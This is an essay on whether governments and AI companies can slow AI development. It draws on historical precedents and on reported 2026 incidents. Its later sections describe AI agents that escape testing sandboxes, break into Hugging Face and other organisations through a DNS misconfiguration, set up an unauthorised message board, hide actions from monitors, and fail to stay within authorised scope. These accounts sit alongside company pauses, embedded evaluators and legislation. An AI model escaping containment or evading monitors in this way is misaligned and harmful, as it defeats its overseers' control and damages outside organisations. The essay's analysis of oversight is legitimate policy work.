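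Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that some critics find OpenAI's proposals unlike New Deal legislation. One of them also accuses OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, while legislators were debating it. Whether or not that is true, New Deal laws bound companies that had fought them. OpenAI's proposals are a list of ideas, so they don't show whether the company would accept binding rules.

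**Nuclear weapons.** Governments have seldom responded to a new technology as quickly as they did to the atomic bomb. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onward. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

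The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Neither country trusted the other enough to go first, so they reached no agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An agreement on AI would raise the same difficulty, since the leading country would have to give up an advantage before it knew whether inspections worked. Plan A partly avoids this by having the United States and China pause together, but the United States would still give up more.

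The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much less ambitious. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and offered the others help with civilian nuclear power if they promised not to build such weapons and accepted inspections. In 1963, John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them now. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American and Soviet protection of allies who might otherwise have built their own.

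OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out those inspections. Scher and colleagues model parts of their draft agreement on existing arms treaties. But for decades the agency mainly checked the sites and materials that governments declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was under inspection, and inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997, governments agreed to give inspectors stronger powers. Under a treaty on AI chips, inspectors would have to look for undeclared sites from the beginning, because a secret project could become dangerous long before anyone had time to amend the rules.

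**The ozone layer.** Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The first version only halved the use of the main CFCs. Governments later tightened it to a near-total ban and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

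The phase-out of CFCs is the most encouraging of the cases, because governments acted on a scientific forecast before most of the expected skin cancers had occurred. But the problem was easier than AI in several ways. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop and sell substitutes. Nobody gained a military advantage by making more. Violations could also be detected in the atmosphere. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell again. Atmospheric monitoring can't detect a secret AI training run, and taking several years to discover one would be too slow.

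### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that all the inventions, discoveries and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 took place in the ten years after 1925. They use this scenario to show what would happen if technology sped up and institutions did not.

In this version of history, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The United States drops the bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they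 would have taken a very different and much riskier course.

The danger comes from uneven acceleration, because if everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, nothing would really change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which the century still takes a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would make the same number of decisions with about a tenth of the time to understand them.

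Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice before its advisers meet. They met to discuss the first Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, which was quick by the agency's usual standards. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would change as much during a month's delay as it does in ten months today.

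Some of these delays are much easier to shorten than others. Legislators could cut a notice period to a day, and AI could help officials draft a treaty overnight. But a trial that checks whether a drug causes harm after two years has to last two years. A government that wants to know whether its rival will keep a promise for five years has to wait five years to find out. Citizens also need time to hear about a proposal, argue about it and replace a government that got it wrong.

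Governments took 15 years to get from a warning about the ozone layer to a working treaty. If technology had been moving ten times as fast, as in the thought experiment, those 15 years would have brought as much technological change as 150 years at the old pace. To keep up, governments would have had to finish the treaty in 18 months, before scientists had done much of the research that persuaded them to sign.

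The thought experiment shows how a tenfold acceleration would affect governments but gives no reason to expect one. MacAskill and Moorhouse base that expectation on their forecast of how fast AI will add to research, which is much more doubtful. They do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall, since it could also bring new medicines and better advice for decision-makers.

### Arguments that AI is different

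The main argument against the historical comparisons is that AI could do the work of adoption itself. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but a capable AI system could study how an insurance company handles claims, write the software to connect its old databases, and answer employees' questions about the new process. If much of the delay in earlier transitions came from a shortage of people who understood the technology, AI could remove that source of delay.

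How much time AI saves depends on what else causes delay. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to plan a new system and write its software, another 18 months to install equipment, and a year to get approval and win the trust of its staff. If AI cuts the first stage to one month, the whole project takes 31 months instead of 48. Even if the first stage were instant, the project would still take 30 months, because the other stages would be no faster.

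But a new firm can avoid some of this work by starting without old equipment. In the 1920s, new buildings let factory owners take full advantage of electric motors, and a firm designed around AI could take customers from one that was slow to change. In software or advertising, where a new firm needs little more than computers and an internet connection, the change might take only a few years. A new hospital or power company would still need land, licences and a lot of money.

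Another argument is that digital copies spread almost instantly. Once a developer has trained a model, it can make a million copies without manufacturing each one. WIPO attributes ChatGPT's rapid spread to the internet, which was already in place. AI companies won't have to repeat the decades of laying cables and selling phones for the next model, so even if those decades fairly count as part of the delay, they offer little reassurance about the future.

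Physical limits apply again when people want to use the copies heavily, because each copy needs chips and electricity to run, and data centres take time to build. Law and trust also slow adoption. A regulator may want results from thousands of patients before approving an AI system for surgery, and a single scandal could set adoption back by years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that physical limits would prevent a century of progress in a decade. They expect rapid progress in fields that need few experiments, and they think researchers could learn far more from each experiment if AI spent the equivalent of millions of years designing it and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments.

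Their figures leave a lot of room for bottlenecks. They calculate that a tenfold acceleration would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress.

However, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic model in a footnote, in which extra researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times as fast. That calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case for a tenfold acceleration is no longer clear when they include it. Their conclusion therefore depends much more on how much research can be done in parallel and how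 quickly ideas become harder to find than on the number of AI researchers.

The historical comparisons are probably still a good guide to hospitals, building sites and government offices, where most of the old causes of delay remain. They are least useful for AI research, because AI companies face few of those delays and no earlier invention could do research on its own successor.

### What history rules out and what it leaves open

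This history doesn't rule out rapid growth from AI, but anyone who predicts that AI will transform the whole economy within two or three years should explain how firms would avoid the delays that slowed electricity and computers. Saying that AI is more powerful isn't enough, because factory owners were still waiting for their old buildings to wear out when electric motors were already better than steam engines. Anyone who predicts a forty-year delay should also explain why AI would take twice as long as the computer.

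Governments can respond within a few years, as the Social Security Act shows, but they have done so most easily when much of the preparation was already done. Officials drafting that Act could study an unemployment insurance law that Wisconsin had passed in 1932, along with decades of European experience. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on an inspection agency founded eleven years earlier. The Montreal negotiators built on a general ozone convention from 1985 and more than a decade of scientific research. By contrast, Britain's factory inspectors started work without a reliable way to check a child's age.

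This is a reason to build the registers, inspection methods and reporting systems for AI before governments agree on how strict the limits should be. They would be useful under several of the rival plans, and they take years to build, which a government may not have once a crisis begins.

We can't tell from history whether governments would act in time on a danger they had never seen. Hiroshima and the ozone hole gave them evidence that was hard to dispute, but the agreement proposed after Hiroshima failed, and the one on ozone took more than two years. If an AI system hid its goals, governments might get no such evidence until it was too late to stop the system. They might still act after a smaller accident, or because enough experts agreed, but in none of these cases did governments give up a major military or economic advantage because of a forecast alone.

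## Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

In one such accident in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other companies then reported escapes. OhmyNews' *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*, a Korean article, counts 13 by the end of September: five at OpenAI, four at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta. The count includes only escapes that the companies chose to disclose.

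The escapes gave companies and governments a strong reason to slow AI development. Their response is the best available evidence on whether they can, though it covers only about five months.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first pause became public on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources into safety work. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

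Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Much less is public about Anthropic's pause, including what it required before resuming, than about OpenAI's.

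OpenAI paused frontier training again on 20 September. By then it had cut its frontier models off from the internet during training and given them an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web where they could practise browsing. According to OpenAI's account in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), a model got out by exploiting an error in the settings for DNS, the system that matches web addresses to computers. During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own defences by telling teams of AI agents, running on the models that were best at hacking, to look for ways out.

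Some attempts to slow AI development in 2026 succeeded. OpenAI paused training of its frontier models for 11 days because of security weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the weaknesses had let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired them and resumed training on 1 October. The repairs also helped other companies, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that a lot of web software uses.

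OpenAI argued that it could restart because the agents had found no route to the internet that was both easy to exploit and hidden from its monitors. It didn't claim that escape had become impossible. Its standard may be reasonable for a system with several layers of defence. But OpenAI's own models did the searching, so the search could have missed a hole that a model found and didn't report.

OpenAI made these decisions itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outsiders could check very little at the time. The company announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security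 overhaul* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

OpenAI can now cut off a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, but someone has to give that order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct in July "reckless" because it had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue.

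On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI still cited Astra as a model it had held back. Shelving the release is better evidence of restraint than an 11-day pause, because delaying a product loses sales and lets competitors get ahead.

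However, OpenAI's own staff can still use the model while it is withheld from customers. Delaying a release therefore slows the spread of the technology much more reliably than it slows progress in capabilities. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, argues that some of the most severe dangers may arise during internal use, long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, sabotage the training of its successor.

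### A letter and three steps

Soon after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, they wanted the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing frontier development, because society "may need the option to buy time". They didn't ask for an immediate pause. MIRI recommends a similar "off switch", which governments would build before deciding whether to use it.

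On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI summarised his proposal as three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would then cooperate globally.

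Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. The second and third steps needed other people's agreement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By mid-October a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

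An earlier project gives some idea of what such access can reveal. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

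So Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Pauses as short as OpenAI's would also offset only a small part of a large speedup. A company working at twice its old speed makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 730 days. If it stopped for 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses, it would still make 2 × (365 − 25) = 680 days' worth.

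METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, outsiders noticed this before Anthropic announced it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

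The public can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which could help settle whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion. McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Plan A accepts this drawback of publication for the sake of better regulation. A regulator with confidential access could avoid some of the problem, but no regulator has that access.

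OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November it named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert the controls on them or on their successors.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring.
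- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had spoken of "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow remits and that none of them can read the internal messages in which employees discuss their work. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the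 arrangement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from what it publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

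That last right at least lets readers know where the gaps are, but it helps only if employees are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed researchers says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

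The companies have not announced any joint limit on their pace. About ten days after Amodei and Altman called for pacing, both companies released new products, which OhmyNews treats as proof that they wanted time to raise money. It cites a draft prospectus in which Anthropic reports a loss of about $8 billion for the previous year. A more charitable explanation is that neither company could stop first without losing ground to competitors. Both explanations fit the launches equally well, and either way voluntary restraint is unlikely to last. An agreement among companies to delay products might also break competition law unless the government approved it.

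### The case against slowing down

President Trump's main objection to a slowdown is China. When asked about stricter rules in the summer, he said he didn't want restrictions that would put the United States second and that China had "virtually no controls", according to Democracy Now!. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", but also said that people had to watch it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the administration's terms for AI companies as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves.

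Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warns that large companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. This suspicion is fair, since Amodei and Altman run two of the leading companies and a limit on everyone's progress could preserve their lead. But it is a better argument against letting them write the rules than against having rules at all. Ferguson himself is investigating several AI companies under existing law.

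Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, answered the argument about China at a New York City Council hearing in October. "China is not our only potential adversary," he said, because American companies may be building another in the form of misaligned AI. The strength of his argument depends on how likely misalignment is. If the danger is small, slowing down gives up growth, better medicines and some military advantage for little benefit.

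Trump's argument is strongest against a slowdown that only the United States adopts. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for international tools, which are meant to prevent China from taking advantage. But someone who opposes American restrictions because of China, and international ones because they are international, has ruled out both ways of slowing down. The administration has at least begun talks with China and might still accept a direct agreement.

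### What governments have done

Most of the government responses are voluntary, and the binding ones deal mainly with disclosure and sales.

| Measure | Legal force | What it covers | Could it halt a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | None | Testing methods, human control and a channel for reporting serious incidents | No |
| White House accord | None | Internal controls, outside auditors and review by company boards | Only if the company itself decides to |
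| California's SB 53 | State law, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans and reports of critical incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law, in effect from January 2027 | Registration, safety plans and incident reports | No |
| EU AI Act | EU law, with fines | Risk assessment and documentation for general-purpose models | No, but it can keep a model off the European market |

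On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, though Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, but that would be slow and uncertain.

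The accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report at about the same time. These deadlines make the promises easier to check, but they don't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

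In late September the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which the White House said would begin by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent later described the aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

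After Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included this, so neither government can easily hold the other to it. An incident channel is more modest but could be more useful, since American and Chinese officials would get used to exchanging bad news. Scher and colleagues want governments to start with this kind of confidence-building. It falls far short of Plan A, in which the two countries have inspectors in each other's data centres.

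**Binding laws.** California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act required developers to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News and Mondaq, and the rest of the law takes effect on 1 January. These laws should give officials better information, and companies that don't comply face fines. But neither law restricts what a company can train once it has filed the required documents.

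In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to withdraw a model from sale in the EU. These powers could influence how American companies test their products, but the Commission can't shut down a training run in the United States.

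Officials have also used older legal powers. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OhmyNews had counted only five disclosed escapes at OpenAI by the end of September. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, but the gap suggests that voluntary disclosure can leave out many incidents.

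### Testimony and stalled bills

Kokotajlo told a Senate hearing around the start of October that AI now writes almost all the code at AI companies, and that engineers act more like managers of AI systems. According to Yeni Asya's *Yapay zekanın risklerine karşı uzmanlardan uyarı*, a Turkish report on the hearing, he described how the agents in the Hugging Face attack had set up an unauthorised message board. He warned that a race to superintelligence could concentrate power in very few hands and raise the risks of world war and bioterrorism. Chris Painter of METR testified that agents could now finish tasks that would take an expert days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, said existing tools couldn't reliably track what models were thinking.

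A few days later, Kokotajlo called for more transparency and a slower pace at the New York City Council hearing. He also read out a statement from a current OpenAI researcher who admitted that he barely looks at raw code any more and finds it hard to scrutinise the models' explanations. This matters for any pause because a manager deciding whether to stop a training run may depend on an AI system's description of it. Embedded evaluators could ask other staff how common the problem is, since this is only one researcher's account.

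The hearing also showed the limits of a council's leverage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own…’* (2026). None of the four companies that testified could give a numerical estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

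In July 2026, members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a separate bill that would require security audits by independent, government-accredited auditors (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). In September, IAPP (2026), a professional association for privacy and AI governance, considered AI safety legislation unlikely to pass before the November elections. In late November, during the dispute over handing control to AI, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to pause advanced AI development before the end of the year, according to VOA.

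### What a managed transition would still need

Companies have the authority to stop their own training, and OpenAI has used it. No one else can order a stop when a company doesn't want one. To do so, a government would need legal powers, a way to reach the right people at any hour, and enough expertise to know which systems to shut down. The Kill Switch Act would provide only the legal powers. The reasoning behind capability-based planning implies that a government would have to prepare all three before an emergency.

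Independent verification has made the most progress, because evaluators now work inside two leading companies. But they are there by invitation, some only for weeks or months, and they examine questions they have negotiated with the company. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the capabilities most relevant to automated research are becoming harder to measure. No case has yet tested whether an embedded evaluator could expose something a company was determined to hide.

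Coordination between rivals has hardly begun. The pauses in 2026 were short, and each company stopped after an incident involving its own models. These pauses are not evidence that a company would stop for a year while a competitor caught up, or act on a forecast if nothing had gone wrong, nor do they show how China would respond to a long American pause. A few more months of incidents might make leaders more willing to cooperate, or people might get used to the incidents.

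The conditions for restarting are also weak. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That is close to what a staged transition requires, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and would judge its own. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company also says frontier training will stay offline until better safeguards justify wider internet access, but doesn't say what those safeguards would be.

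A company could set a much clearer condition in advance, such as resuming only after outside testers with a fixed compute budget have failed to get a model onto the internet undetected. The accord's auditors could run such a test, but for now the companies will hire the auditors themselves and can resume regardless of what the auditors find.
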